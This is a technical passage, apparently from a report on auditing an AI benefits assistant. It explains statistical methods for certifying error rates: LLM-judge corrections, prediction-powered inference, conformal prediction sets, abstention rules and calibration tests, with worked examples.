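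GPT-5.2 did poorly at predicting which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, agreeing with people 68.34% of the time in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports its agreement separately for each winning model. Between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 matched 82% of the votes for Claude and 64% of the votes for Gemini. With Qwen3-235B in place of Gemini, the figures were 64% and 50%. These are rough estimates from 40 to 50 votes per pair, and preference is partly a matter of taste, so some of the disagreement doesn't reflect an error by the judge. A newer judge given the benefits handbook could do much better, but the agency would have to measure that on its own questions.

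### The "Noisy but Valid" test

An auditor who knows a judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) can calculate the true error rate from the share of answers the judge flags. That share equals FPR + (TPR − FPR) × the true error rate, so the true error rate equals (flagged share − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. But the auditor has to estimate TPR and FPR from a limited number of human marks.

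Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this correction into a certification test. Caseworkers mark a small random sample of answers, and the judge marks the same sample, which yields estimates of its TPR and FPR. The judge then marks a much larger random sample alone. Instead of correcting the flagged share, the auditor converts the threshold to the judge's scale. If t is the agency's threshold, the converted threshold is:

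> t′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × t

The auditor can't certify every assistant whose flagged share falls below t′, because chance affects both the flagged share and the estimated rates. The test therefore subtracts a margin:

> cut-off = t′ − 1.645 × √( t′(1 − t′)/N + t² · TPR(1 − TPR)/w + (1 − t)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/c )

N is the number of answers that only the judge marked, and w and c are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the human-marked sample. The three terms under the root account for random variation in the flagged share, the estimated TPR and the estimated FPR.

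Suppose the agency's caseworkers mark 500 answers and find 25 wrong, the judge marks another 10,000, and the estimated rates are again about 0.90 and 0.05. The 5% error threshold then corresponds to a flagged share of 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05, or 9.25%. The square root comes to 1.04 percentage points and the margin to 1.7, so the cut-off is about 7.5%. An assistant with a true error rate near 3% would have about that flagged share, so it would pass only about half the time. Its human-marked sample would typically contain 15 errors instead of 25, but that barely changes the cut-off.

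Uncertainty about the FPR accounts for 84% of the variance under the square root, so more judge marks would hardly help. With a million marks, the error rate at which a model passes half the time would rise only from 3.0% to 3.1%.

### Comparison with human marks alone

The agency would do better to ignore this judge and run an exact binomial test on the 500 caseworker marks, which allows up to 16 errors. An assistant with a 3% error rate passes that test about two times in three, and one with a 3.3% error rate passes half the time.

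Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge helps. With plenty of judge marks and a true error rate of p, their test beats human marks alone if and only if:

> (TPR − FPR)² > [ t² · TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − t)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ]

For an assistant with a 3% error rate, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 1.78. If the TPR stayed at 0.90, the FPR would have to fall below about 1.7% before the judge was worth using. The same judge would pass easily if the agency tolerated 25% errors and the assistant made 15%, because false alarms would make up a much smaller share of the flags. So the test suits mediocre systems and loose thresholds better than it suits the agency's fairly good assistant and strict threshold.

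Experiments by Feng and colleagues fit this pattern. They used two collections of online comments labelled for abuse (Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive) and SafeRLHF, which has safety labels for answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B. In the comment experiments, they evaluated small toxicity classifiers, one of which got 41% of its cases wrong. The test did better than human marks alone when the judge was good or the classifier was weak, and worse when the judge was poor. In simulations with a 25% threshold and a true positive rate of 0.95, it was clearly better at a false positive rate of 0.05 and no better than human marks at 0.50.

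They also compared the test with an ideal version that knows the judge's true rates, and found that having to estimate those rates greatly reduces the test's power. In the agency's case, the ideal version would pass an assistant with a 4.4% error rate half the time, while the real test would pass an assistant that often only if its error rate were 3.0%. Better prompts narrow the gap by improving the judge. On Jigsaw, flagging an answer only when two judges with different prompts agreed raised the TPR and lowered the FPR. But an auditor who tries several judges must choose between them using a separate set of human marks, or the chosen judge's rates will look better than they are.

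### Does the guarantee hold for small samples?

*Noisy but Valid* claims finite-sample control of wrongful passes, but its proof establishes less than that. The 1.645 in the cut-off is a bell-curve approximation, so the theorem limits the chance of a wrongful pass only to 5% plus a remainder, which shrinks as the square roots of N, w and c grow. With 25 wrong answers, 1/√25 is 0.2, but the theorem doesn't give the constant that multiplies it, so it can't rule out a chance well above 5% for the agency's test. Wrongful passes stayed within 5% in the simulations, which is reassuring, but the main simulations used a 25% threshold, where 100 human-marked answers already include about 25 wrong ones.

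The margin can also be too small. In one of the paper's illustrations, the judge caught every error among 25 human-marked tweets. The estimated TPR was exactly 1, so its term in the margin was zero, just as the usual error bars have zero width when a test finds no errors. The test then certified the classifier with the 41% error rate as below the 30% threshold. This example shows how a small sample can hide uncertainty. It doesn't show that the test fails too often, because it is a single chosen case and any 5% test will sometimes pass a bad system. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may fail when there are very few human marks or errors are rare, and they suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as future work.

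An auditor can already get an exact guarantee by putting separate Clopper-Pearson bounds on the flagged share, the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and dividing the 5% chance of error among them. But this makes the test so strict that, with the agency's numbers, an assistant would need a true error rate of roughly 1% to pass half the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same two samples without estimating a TPR or an FPR. It takes the judge's flagged share in the large sample and subtracts the amount by which the judge overcounted in the human-marked one:

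> estimated error rate = J − (j − h)

The estimated error rate is J − (j − h), where J is the share of answers the judge flags in the large sample, j is the share it flags in the human-marked sample, and h is the share humans find wrong in that human-marked sample. If the judge flags 7.6% of the 10,000 answers and 8.4% of the 500, and caseworkers find 3.4% of the 500 wrong, the estimate is 7.6 − (8.4 − 3.4), or 2.6%. The judge's bias, even if large, cancels on average because it affects both samples equally.

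A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ, so the estimate becomes h + λ(J − j). A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. With a weight of 0.4, the same figures give an estimate of 3.1%. The auditor picks the weight that minimises the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and has little effect on the estimate.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than the judge-error correction unless the judge is perfect, when the two tie. On the chatbot votes, PPI++ intervals were about a third as wide. Their formulas give these results for the agency's 500 human marks and 10,000 judge marks, using a bell-curve margin throughout:

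| Method | Standard error at a 5% error rate, in percentage points | True error rate that passes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks alone | 0.97 | 3.4% |
| Judge-error correction | 1.22 | 3.0% |
| PPI | 1.05 | 3.3% |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.76 | 3.7% |
| Judge-error correction with known rates | 0.34 | 4.4% |

PPI++ is the only method that makes this judge useful without outside knowledge of its TPR and FPR. It makes the 500 human marks as informative as about 820. The extra answers and judge marks would cost about $920, while another 320 caseworker marks would cost about $1,300, so the saving is only about $380. If the judge had a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.13, a gap equal to the best that Fiedler measured, the 500 marks would be only as informative as about 590.

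Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, no correction method can cut the number of human labels by more than half. This limit applies to the agency's judge, which marks 94.75% of answers correctly when the assistant gets 95% right. In practice, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings.

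PPI's usual intervals rely on the bell curve, so they lack the binomial bound's exact guarantee. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of PPI assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, so they can't simply be combined with adaptive sampling. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the judge's rates to a plausible range. A version that also groups answers by the judge's confidence cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The method allows some bias to reduce error, which is reasonable for tracking quality but risky for a certificate, because a bias in the assistant's favour raises the chance of a wrongful pass.

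### Judges whose mistakes depend on the model

If a judge has the same TPR and FPR whatever model it marks, an auditor using the judge-error correction can measure those rates once and reuse them for the next assistant, whereas PPI needs new human marks for each assistant.

In Fiedler's biology results, reusing the same judge error rates across models made a wrong comparison worse. Both judges were much better at marking Qwen 2.5 7B than Gemma 3 12B, whose wrong answers they often accepted as correct. For Mistral Large, TPR − FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw judge marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with shared error rates widened the deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate human marks correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points, and its interval,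 from 5.9 to 23.7, also missed the true value. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for a better formula. The agency needs human marks on the assistant it is buying, and may need new ones after a model update.

A judge from the assistant's own provider may be biased, because models may favour answers like their own. Dorner and colleagues list this self-preference among the known biases of judges, but it can be hard to isolate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used one company's models as both agents and judges, and states that it can't separate the faults of that family from those of judge models in general. Fiedler's data allow a partial test, since Google makes both Gemma 4, a judge, and Gemma 3, a model under test. Gemma 4 was worse at marking Gemma 3 than Qwen, but so was Mistral Large, so a shared provider doesn't explain the gap.

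Gaps in knowledge that the assistant and the judge share seem at least as worrying for the agency. If both learned last year's income limit, the judge will approve the answers that do the most damage. This would show up as a low TPR when the judge's verdicts are compared with human marks, but the estimate would be rough. With 25 wrong answers, an estimated TPR of 0.90 has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Using a judge from another provider, with the current handbook in its prompt, makes shared errors less likely.

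### When the experts disagree

Both corrections assume the human marks are right, so they can't fix human mistakes, and neither can a larger sample. If caseworkers miss 30% of wrong answers, an assistant with a 6% error rate appears to have one of 4.2%. If they catch every wrong answer but also reject 2% of the right ones, an assistant with a 3% error rate appears to have one of 4.9% and will almost certainly fail.

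Even people trained for the task can give very different marks. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), annotators labelled evaluative language in TED talks, and their labels were compared with a senior linguist's. For one category, passing judgement on people's behaviour, the annotators reached a score of 0.50 in only one subject area. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess AI answers about business decisions, notes that another batch of evaluators would have produced different numbers. Benefit rules are more definite than either task, but caseworkers will still interpret some of them differently.

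The agency can measure this by having two caseworkers mark the same answers independently, without seeing the judge's marks, and asking a senior colleague to settle the differences. Double marking all 630 answers would add 53 hours. Double marking 100 of them would add about eight hours and show whether disagreement is large compared with the 5% threshold. The certificate should state who made the final decisions, since a different panel might have certified a different error rate.

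Some questions have no settled answer even for the senior colleague. A citizen may ask whether to claim now or wait until a new job starts, or whether the agency is likely to grant a discretionary hardship payment. The agency could write a marking rule for these questions, such as one that requires a good answer to explain the criteria and refer the citizen to a caseworker. It could also remove them from the target population, as long as the certificate reports how many it removed.

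If disputed answers stay in the test without a rule for scoring them, the auditor can calculate the result twice, first counting them all as correct and then all as wrong. The 630-answer test allows 22 errors. With 15 clearly wrong answers and 5 disputed ones, the assistant has at most 20 errors and passes either way. With 15 clearly wrong and 12 disputed, it could have as many as 27, so the result depends on how the disputes are settled. In that case, the auditor should withhold the certificate until the agency decides what a correct answer would be.

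## Answer sets with a guaranteed chance of containing the truth

With a certified error rate of 3%, the agency knows how often the assistant fails, but not which answers to distrust. Once caseworkers have determined the right answers to a few hundred questions, the auditor can use them to build a wrapper, a program around the model that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. If a citizen asks how far back a claim can be dated, the wrapper might return "four weeks" alone, or both "four weeks" and "eight weeks" if the model's uncertainty seems high. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing these sets so that they contain the right answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It works with any model and any distribution of questions, as long as the reference questions and future ones are exchangeable.

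### How split conformal prediction works

The auditor starts by choosing a score for how odd an answer looks as a reply to a given question. If the interface returns log-probabilities, for example, the score could be one minus the probability that the model gives to the answer. The auditor then draws n questions at random, gets the right answer to each from a caseworker, and calculates the score of every right answer. These questions form the reference sample, which most papers call a calibration set. If a is the allowed chance of missing the right answer, the cut-off is the reference score at this rank, counting from the smallest:

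> k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up

For a new question, the prediction set contains every candidate answer whose score is at or below the cut-off. With 500 reference questions and a = 10%, (n + 1)(1 − a) is 450.9, so the cut-off is the 451st smallest score.

The score of the new question's right answer is unknown, but by exchangeability it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 501 when ranked together with the 500 reference scores. The prediction set contains the right answer whenever this score is among the 451 smallest, which has a probability of 451/501, or 90.02%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general theorem that coverage is at least 1 − a, and at most 1/(n + 1) above that if no two scores are equal. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the score is. Random scores would still give 90% coverage,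 but the sets would be too large to be useful.

The 90% is an average over all the reference samples the auditor might have drawn, but the agency relies on only one of them. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the coverage from a single reference sample as a separate quantity. If the scores are independent and have no ties, this coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) sets out. With parameters 451 and 50, the coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, and about one reference sample in 20 gives coverage below 87.7%.

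An auditor who wants at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence can use the 462nd smallest score as the cut-off instead of the 451st. This leaves 38 of the 500 right answers above the cut-off, which is the largest number of errors in 500 that passes the binomial test for a 10% threshold.

### Scores from repeated sampling

Log-probabilities are a convenient score when an auditor can get them. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) used log-probabilities returned by the interface for closed GPT models to build 90% prediction sets for medical multiple-choice questions. The strongest models no longer return them, so an auditor testing those models needs a score based only on text.

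Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, proposed such a score in a method called LofreeCP. The wrapper asks the model the same question some 20 or 30 times. Estimating the model's exact probabilities would take thousands of samples per question, but conformal prediction only needs a ranking, and answers that come up more often tend to be more probable. LofreeCP scores each distinct answer as follows:

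> score = −F + λ₁ × H − λ₂ × S

F is the share of samples that give this answer. H is the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 if all the samples agree to 1 if they all differ. S is the answer's similarity in meaning to the most common answer, and the formula omits it when scoring that most common answer. The auditor chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂ on a separate set of questions. Frequency alone produces many ties, which make the sets larger than necessary. Entropy breaks ties between answers to different questions, and similarity breaks ties between answers to the same question.

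Suppose the assistant answers the backdating question "four weeks" 14 times out of 20, "eight weeks" four times and "13 weeks" twice. The entropy is 0.27. With λ₁ at 1 and no similarity term, the scores are −0.43, 0.07 and 0.17. If the reference sample gave a cut-off of 0.10, the prediction set would contain "four weeks" and "eight weeks".

Su and colleagues tested the method, LofreeCP, on small open models that are now old. With Llama-2-13B on trivia questions and a coverage target of 80%, it achieved 80.1% coverage with an average of 2.19 answers per set. The best rival method, which used the model's internal probabilities, needed 2.25. On a harder set of web questions, LofreeCP needed 5.33 answers to reach 65% coverage, while a rival needed 4.54. Set size also depended on temperature, which an auditor can no longer adjust on several newer closed models.

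The agency would have to keep drawing 20 samples per question after the audit, because the guarantee applies only to the wrapper as the auditor tested it. At the GPT-6 Astra prices used earlier, this would cost about $48,000 a month for 40,000 questions, compared with $2,400 for single answers.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applied a simpler version to closed models. The wrapper ranks answers by frequency alone, and a person checks whether the most common one is right. The reliability level is the number of reference questions on which that answer is right, divided by n + 1. GPT-4.1, now several generations old, reached 94.6% on school maths problems and 96.8% on questions that invite common misconceptions. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached only 66.5% on a broad test of academic knowledge. Stopping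 early when the samples agreed cut query costs by about half.

Mouzouni suggests that 50 to 100 checks are enough, which seems optimistic for a certificate. If the most common answer is right on 48 of 50 questions, the reliability level is 48/51, or 94.1%. This guarantee holds on average over reference samples, but the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on accuracy from the same 50 checks is only 87.9% at 95% confidence.

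### When the right answer never appears

A wrapper built on sampling can only return answers that the model has produced. If the right answer to a reference question never appears among the samples, LofreeCP gives that question an infinite score. A few infinite scores do no harm because they stay above the cut-off. But with 500 reference questions and a 10% target, the cut-off is the 451st-lowest score, so 50 infinite scores make it infinite. Every prediction set must then contain all possible answers, which makes the sets useless to the agency.

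If the wrapper returns only sampled answers, coverage falls short of the target because it can't exceed the share of questions for which the right answer was sampled. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) measured this ceiling with 50 sampled answers per question and a 90% target. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, coverage was 36.7% for Qwen3-8B and 20.7% for a small Gemma 4 model. Both figures exactly matched the share of questions for which the right answer appeared among the samples. Across six datasets, that share rose only from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for the larger Qwen3-32B.

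The same limit can apply to a closed model. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini produced a right answer within 25 samples on about 85% of competition maths problems. No cut-off could therefore have given 90% coverage unless the wrapper sometimes declined to answer.

The agency's assistant has a large advantage because it can look up the handbook. If it is right 97% of the time, a single answer gives 90% coverage and the sets add nothing. They become useful at a higher target, such as 99%. The cut-off is then the 496th score, so the right answer can be missing from the samples for at most four of the 500 reference questions.

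An auditor can estimate the ceiling from the reference sample before promising any level of coverage. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest achievable miss rate by dividing the number of questions with no right answer among the samples by n + 1, where n is the number of reference questions. This estimate is very slightly optimistic. With 50 such questions out of 500, it gives 9.98%, which would put a 10% miss-rate target just within reach. The paper's own rule for setting the cut-off allows for one more miss and gives 10.2%, which puts the target just out of reach.

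*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) restores full coverage by adding a candidate called "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model has not produced. To decide when to include it, the wrapper estimates the missing mass, the probability that another sample would bring a new answer. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. For example, if two answers appear exactly once in 20 samples, the estimate is 10%. On school maths problems with a 95% target, 16% of the sets included "everything else", compared with 61% and 70% for two earlier methods.

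The missing mass can be a poor guide to whether the model is wrong. An assistant that learned last year's income limit may repeat it 20 times, so the estimated missing mass is zero even though the answer is out of date. Coverage remains valid because such questions also appear in the reference sample and raise the cut-off, but many more sets then include "everything else". In Azizi's comparison on open models, a rule based on the Good-Turing estimate added a warning label to 88% of questions. A detector trained to recognise missing answers added the label to 46% and still kept combined coverage above 90%.

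Sampling methods also need a program that decides which answers mean the same thing. If it treats "within four weeks" and "after four weeks" as one answer, the prediction set can count as containing the truth even when the answer a citizen would read is false. The auditor should therefore have caseworkers check the groupings as well as the answers.

### Removing unsupported statements

Most benefits advice runs to several sentences, and a citizen can't do much with five alternative letters. In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto proposed conformal factuality, in which the wrapper splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a cut-off. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to set the cut-off using reference answers, based on how low it could go in each one before a false claim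 got through.

The auditor can do this by giving each reference answer a score equal to the confidence of its most confident false claim. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible score. Suppose 15 of 500 reference answers contain a false claim, and the agency will accept false claims in 1% of filtered answers. The cut-off is the 496th smallest score, which is the 11th smallest among those 15. If the wrapper deletes every claim whose confidence is at or below the cut-off, then on average at least 99% of filtered answers will contain no false claim.

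An empty answer would also satisfy this guarantee, and the filter may delete true statements that matter. "You can claim this benefit" is dangerous advice if the filter has removed the sentence about the savings limit. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite guarantee, that a filter keeps at least a chosen share of the relevant content with a chosen probability. The agency could use such a filter to pick out handbook passages for caseworkers. Across seven tasks, with 100 reference examples each, the method cut the retained text by up to about half compared with hand-written prompts at the same coverage. The guarantee doesn't limit how much irrelevant or false text the filter keeps, so it doesn't replace a filter that removes false statements.

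A wrapper can also make a claim vaguer instead of deleting it, for instance by dropping an unsupported year from a sentence about a treaty. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* on GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 factual prompts. The wrapper raised the share of supported claims from 92.3% to 98.65% and kept 11,085 of 11,705 claims in some form. Deleting doubtful claims raised the share to 98.77% but kept fewer claims.

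They don't present this as a full conformal guarantee, because they used the same data to choose the cut-offs and to check them. Their figures are also per claim rather than per answer. With nearly five claims per answer, about 6% of the answers would still contain an unsupported claim if such claims were scattered at random.

### Controlling an average loss

Coverage treats a set as either right or wrong, but some mistakes are partial. Suppose a citizen asks which documents to send with a claim, and the wrapper lists every document that appears in at least a certain share of the model's samples. A list that omits one of four required documents has a loss of 0.25. Conformal risk control keeps the average of such a loss below a limit a. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never increase as the list gets longer. The auditor chooses the shortest lists that satisfy this condition:

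> (total loss on the reference sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a

With 500 reference questions and a limit of 5%, the total loss on those questions can be at most 24.05, because adding 1, the worst possible loss on the new question, must keep the average over all 501 within 5%. If an auditor already knew the new question's loss and chose the shortest lists that kept this average within 5%, the expected loss on the new question would be at most 5%, by exchangeability. The real auditor assumes the worst about that question, so the lists are at least as long and the loss is equal or smaller. Li and colleagues use the same condition to set the cut-off for prediction sets, with a loss of 1 for a set that contains no right answer and 0 for any other.

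### Rules for declining to answer

A public service will often prefer a wrapper that gives one answer when the model seems sure and otherwise passes the question to a caseworker. One guarantee limits the joint probability that the assistant answers and is wrong. Risk control can provide it, because answering fewer questions never increases that probability. But the error rate among the questions the assistant does answer can exceed the limit. If it answers half of all questions and gets 8% of those wrong, the joint probability is only 4%, which meets a 5% limit.

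In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the error rate among answered questions is more useful, since anyone can see how often a model declines. Their method doesn't suit an outside auditor because its best score uses the model's internal activity. They also treat the accuracy observed in the reference sample as the true accuracy when computing their bound, so the guarantee can be too strong when the sample is small.

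An auditor can get a sound guarantee by testing a series of rules, as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, does. The auditor fixes the order of the rules in advance, begins with the strictest and stops at the first one that fails. Suppose caseworkers mark the most common of 20 sampled answers to each of 1,000 questions and find 70 wrong. Using the Clopper-Pearson bound at each step, the auditor might get these results:

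| Samples that must agree | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 600 | 12 | 3.2% |
| At least 18 | 780 | 25 | 4.4% |
| At least 16 | 850 | 36 | 5.6% |

The third rule fails the 5% limit, so the auditor certifies the second. Testing several rules doesn't weaken the guarantee here, because the auditor can't certify any bad rule without passing the earliest bad one in the series, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

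Kotte also calculates the minimum share of questions a wrapper must decline. If the overall error rate is μ, the limit on the error rate among answered questions is a, and the assistant answers a share p of questions, then at most a × p of all questions are answered wrongly. The declined questions make up 1 − p of the total, and at worst the assistant would have got all of them wrong. Since μ can't exceed the sum of these two shares, the wrapper must decline at least (μ − a)/(1 − a) of all questions. In the example this minimum is 2.1%, but reaching it would require a perfect score, so that the wrapper declined only wrong answers. The certified rule declines 22%, which would leave caseworkers with 8,800 questions a month.

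If the model is poor or the limit is strict, there may be no rule to certify. Kotte tested 716 combinations of open models, datasets, scores and limits. The best of three bounds certified only 80 of them at strict limits. In many of the others, the model's overall error rate was far above the limit.

The agency's original claim counted refusals as wrong, so the agency would have to rewrite it for this wrapper. The new certificate should state one upper limit for the error rate among answered questions and another for the share of questions declined.

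### Averages, individuals and groups

All these guarantees apply to the auditor's wrapper and provide very little information about the model inside it. Even a terrible model can have 90% coverage if its sets are large enough or include "everything else" often enough. A certificate should therefore report the average size of the sets and how often they are uninformative. If the agency shows citizens only the first answer in each set, the coverage guarantee no longer applies to what they read. The guarantee also may not hold after a model update, because the reference scores may no longer be exchangeable with new ones.

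Coverage is an average over the target population, not the probability that any particular set contains the truth. It can be well below average for sets with a single answer, even though these look the most trustworthy. Su and colleagues grouped sets by size in their Llama-2-13B experiments and found that one rival method had 70.0% coverage overall but only 49.4% in the worst group.

The agency might ask for 90% coverage on every individual question, but no useful method can promise that without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews the results that rule it out. Suppose a wrong answer to one question in the agency's log were right and everything else stayed the same. A reference sample of 500 from the log's 80,000 questions has only a 0.6% chance of including that question, so the auditor would almost always see the same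 data in the real and imagined cases. A promise that holds for every distribution must hold in the imagined case, so the prediction set must contain that answer at least 89% of the time in the real case too. The same is true of every other wrong answer, including nonsensical ones.

An auditor can still guarantee coverage for groups. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) notes that a separate guarantee holds for each class if the auditor sets the cut-off within that class. The same applies to groups that the wrapper can identify from the question, such as questions from carers. Carers send 2% of the questions. Without a separate cut-off for them, the sets could miss the right answer to every carer's question and total coverage would still be 90%, provided it was 91.8% on the other questions.

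Each group needs its own reference sample. For a 10% target miss rate, the sample must have at least nine questions, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of questions. A random sample of 500 would include about ten questions from carers, giving coverage for that group a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Drawing 100 questions directly from carers would reduce it to 3 points.

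Grouping questions doesn't remove the ceiling on coverage from sampled answers. Azizi trained a classifier to predict from a question alone whether the right answer would appear among the samples, then used a cut-off to select the questions that seemed answerable. If the classifier is wrong about a share r of the selected group, coverage in that group lies between 1 − a − r and 1 − r. For a 90% target (a = 10%) and r = 4%, that is between 86% and 96%. In the experiments, the classifier was wrong much more often than 4% of the time, and average coverage rose only from 65% over all questions to 74% in the selected group, well below the target.

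## Testing whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A prediction set shows uncertainty by listing alternatives, but the agency may prefer a single answer with a confidence score. Answers with 99% confidence could go straight to the citizen, and answers with 70% could go to a caseworker first. This only works if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Like an error rate, calibration describes a whole target population and doesn't show whether any one answer is right.

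### Three sources of a confidence number

The cheapest way to get a confidence score is to instruct the model to end every answer with a probability from 0 to 100, which adds only a few tokens and works on any model that returns text. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on human feedback can state confidence that is more reliable than their internal probabilities. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user. An auditor who pastes answers into a new conversation and asks how likely they are to be right may therefore get different numbers from one who asks in the original reply, so the certificate has to specify the instruction as well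 as the model snapshot.

Testers can also estimate confidence from how often repeated answers agree. If the assistant answers the backdating question "four weeks" in 14 samples out of 20, its confidence in that answer is 70%. This method doesn't rely on the assistant's own report of its confidence, but it measures only consistency, so an assistant that always gives last year's income limit would score 100% confidence in an outdated answer.

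Agreement is also expensive to measure precisely. Suppose the auditor wants to know how often the model would give a certain answer to one question, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. In the worst case, where the true share is one half, the number of samples is:

> n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 9,604

That would cost $576 for a single question at the GPT-6 Astra prices used earlier. With 20 samples and a share of 70%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The auditor can accept this noise, define confidence as the share among exactly 20 samples, and test whether that share is calibrated. The agency then has to keep drawing 20 samples per question, as with prediction sets.

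The third source, log-probabilities, is unavailable for the strongest closed models. Even where an interface returns them, testers must choose how to combine them into one figure for the whole answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 98%, has a probability of 45%. Many researchers correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which is 98% here. Neither figure is obviously the chance that the answer is right, since the model could have said the same thing in many other ways.

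Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model may be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly on another. They also count hedging and refusals as signals, because those are what users read. A word like "probably" has no agreed numerical value, so an auditor would have to assign it one before testing it.

### Expected calibration error depends on the bins

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts marked answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

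> ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers with confidence near 85%, of which 95 are right, and 100 with confidence near 95%, of which 85 are right. It is less accurate when it is more confident. But if the auditor puts all the answers in one bin from 80% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the expected calibration error is zero. With two bins split at 90%, the error is 10 percentage points.

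Narrower bins don't solve the problem. If the stated confidences all differ slightly, narrow enough bins will hold one answer each. A right answer given with 95% confidence then has a gap of 5 points, and a wrong one has a gap of 95. The ECE for the same 200 answers comes to 18.5 points, but a perfectly calibrated assistant with the same stated confidences would get about 17.5, so almost all of the measured error is noise.

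This problem also affects real comparisons. *T-Cal* (2022), a paper on testing calibration, examined an image classifier after several attempts to correct its confidence. One version with a measured ECE of 1.84% passed its calibration test, while another with 1.57% failed, although the two versions needed slightly different tests.

### Why fine-grained scores defeat any sample

Better binning can't fully solve the problem. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) studied scores that can take a continuum of values, as log-probabilities can, so that a sample almost never contains the same score twice. Each answer with a score near 70% might have a 70% chance of being right. Alternatively, every answer at 70.0134% might be right and every answer at 70.0135% wrong, with right values making up 70% of the total in no visible pattern. The marked answers would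 look the same in both cases, although the true ECE is zero in the first and 42 points in the second.

Gupta and colleagues prove that any method of putting confidence intervals around the accuracy at each such score must sometimes give uselessly wide intervals if it is valid for every distribution. At 95% confidence, there is always some distribution for which the average width is at least 45 percentage points, however many answers the auditor marks. A provider can't fix this with temperature scaling, a popular formula that stretches or shrinks all the confidence scores. The formula keeps different scores different, so it can't guarantee calibration for every distribution.

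*T-Cal* proves a similar result for tests. For any test that wrongly rejects a calibrated model at most 5% of the time, there are models with an ECE of 0.1 that it also rejects at most about 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random. This holds even if the gap between confidence and accuracy has to change continuously, because the gap can still swing between positive and negative too quickly for the test to detect from its finite sample.

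An auditor can test calibration if they assume that the gap between stated confidence and accuracy varies smoothly with confidence. If the gap changes at most in proportion to the change in confidence, the smallest ECE that *T-Cal* can reliably detect shrinks as n^(−2/5), where n is the number of marked answers. Detecting an error one-tenth the size then takes about 316 times as many answers. The smoothness assumption seems reasonable for many models, but *T-Cal* acknowledges that it is hard to verify on real data.

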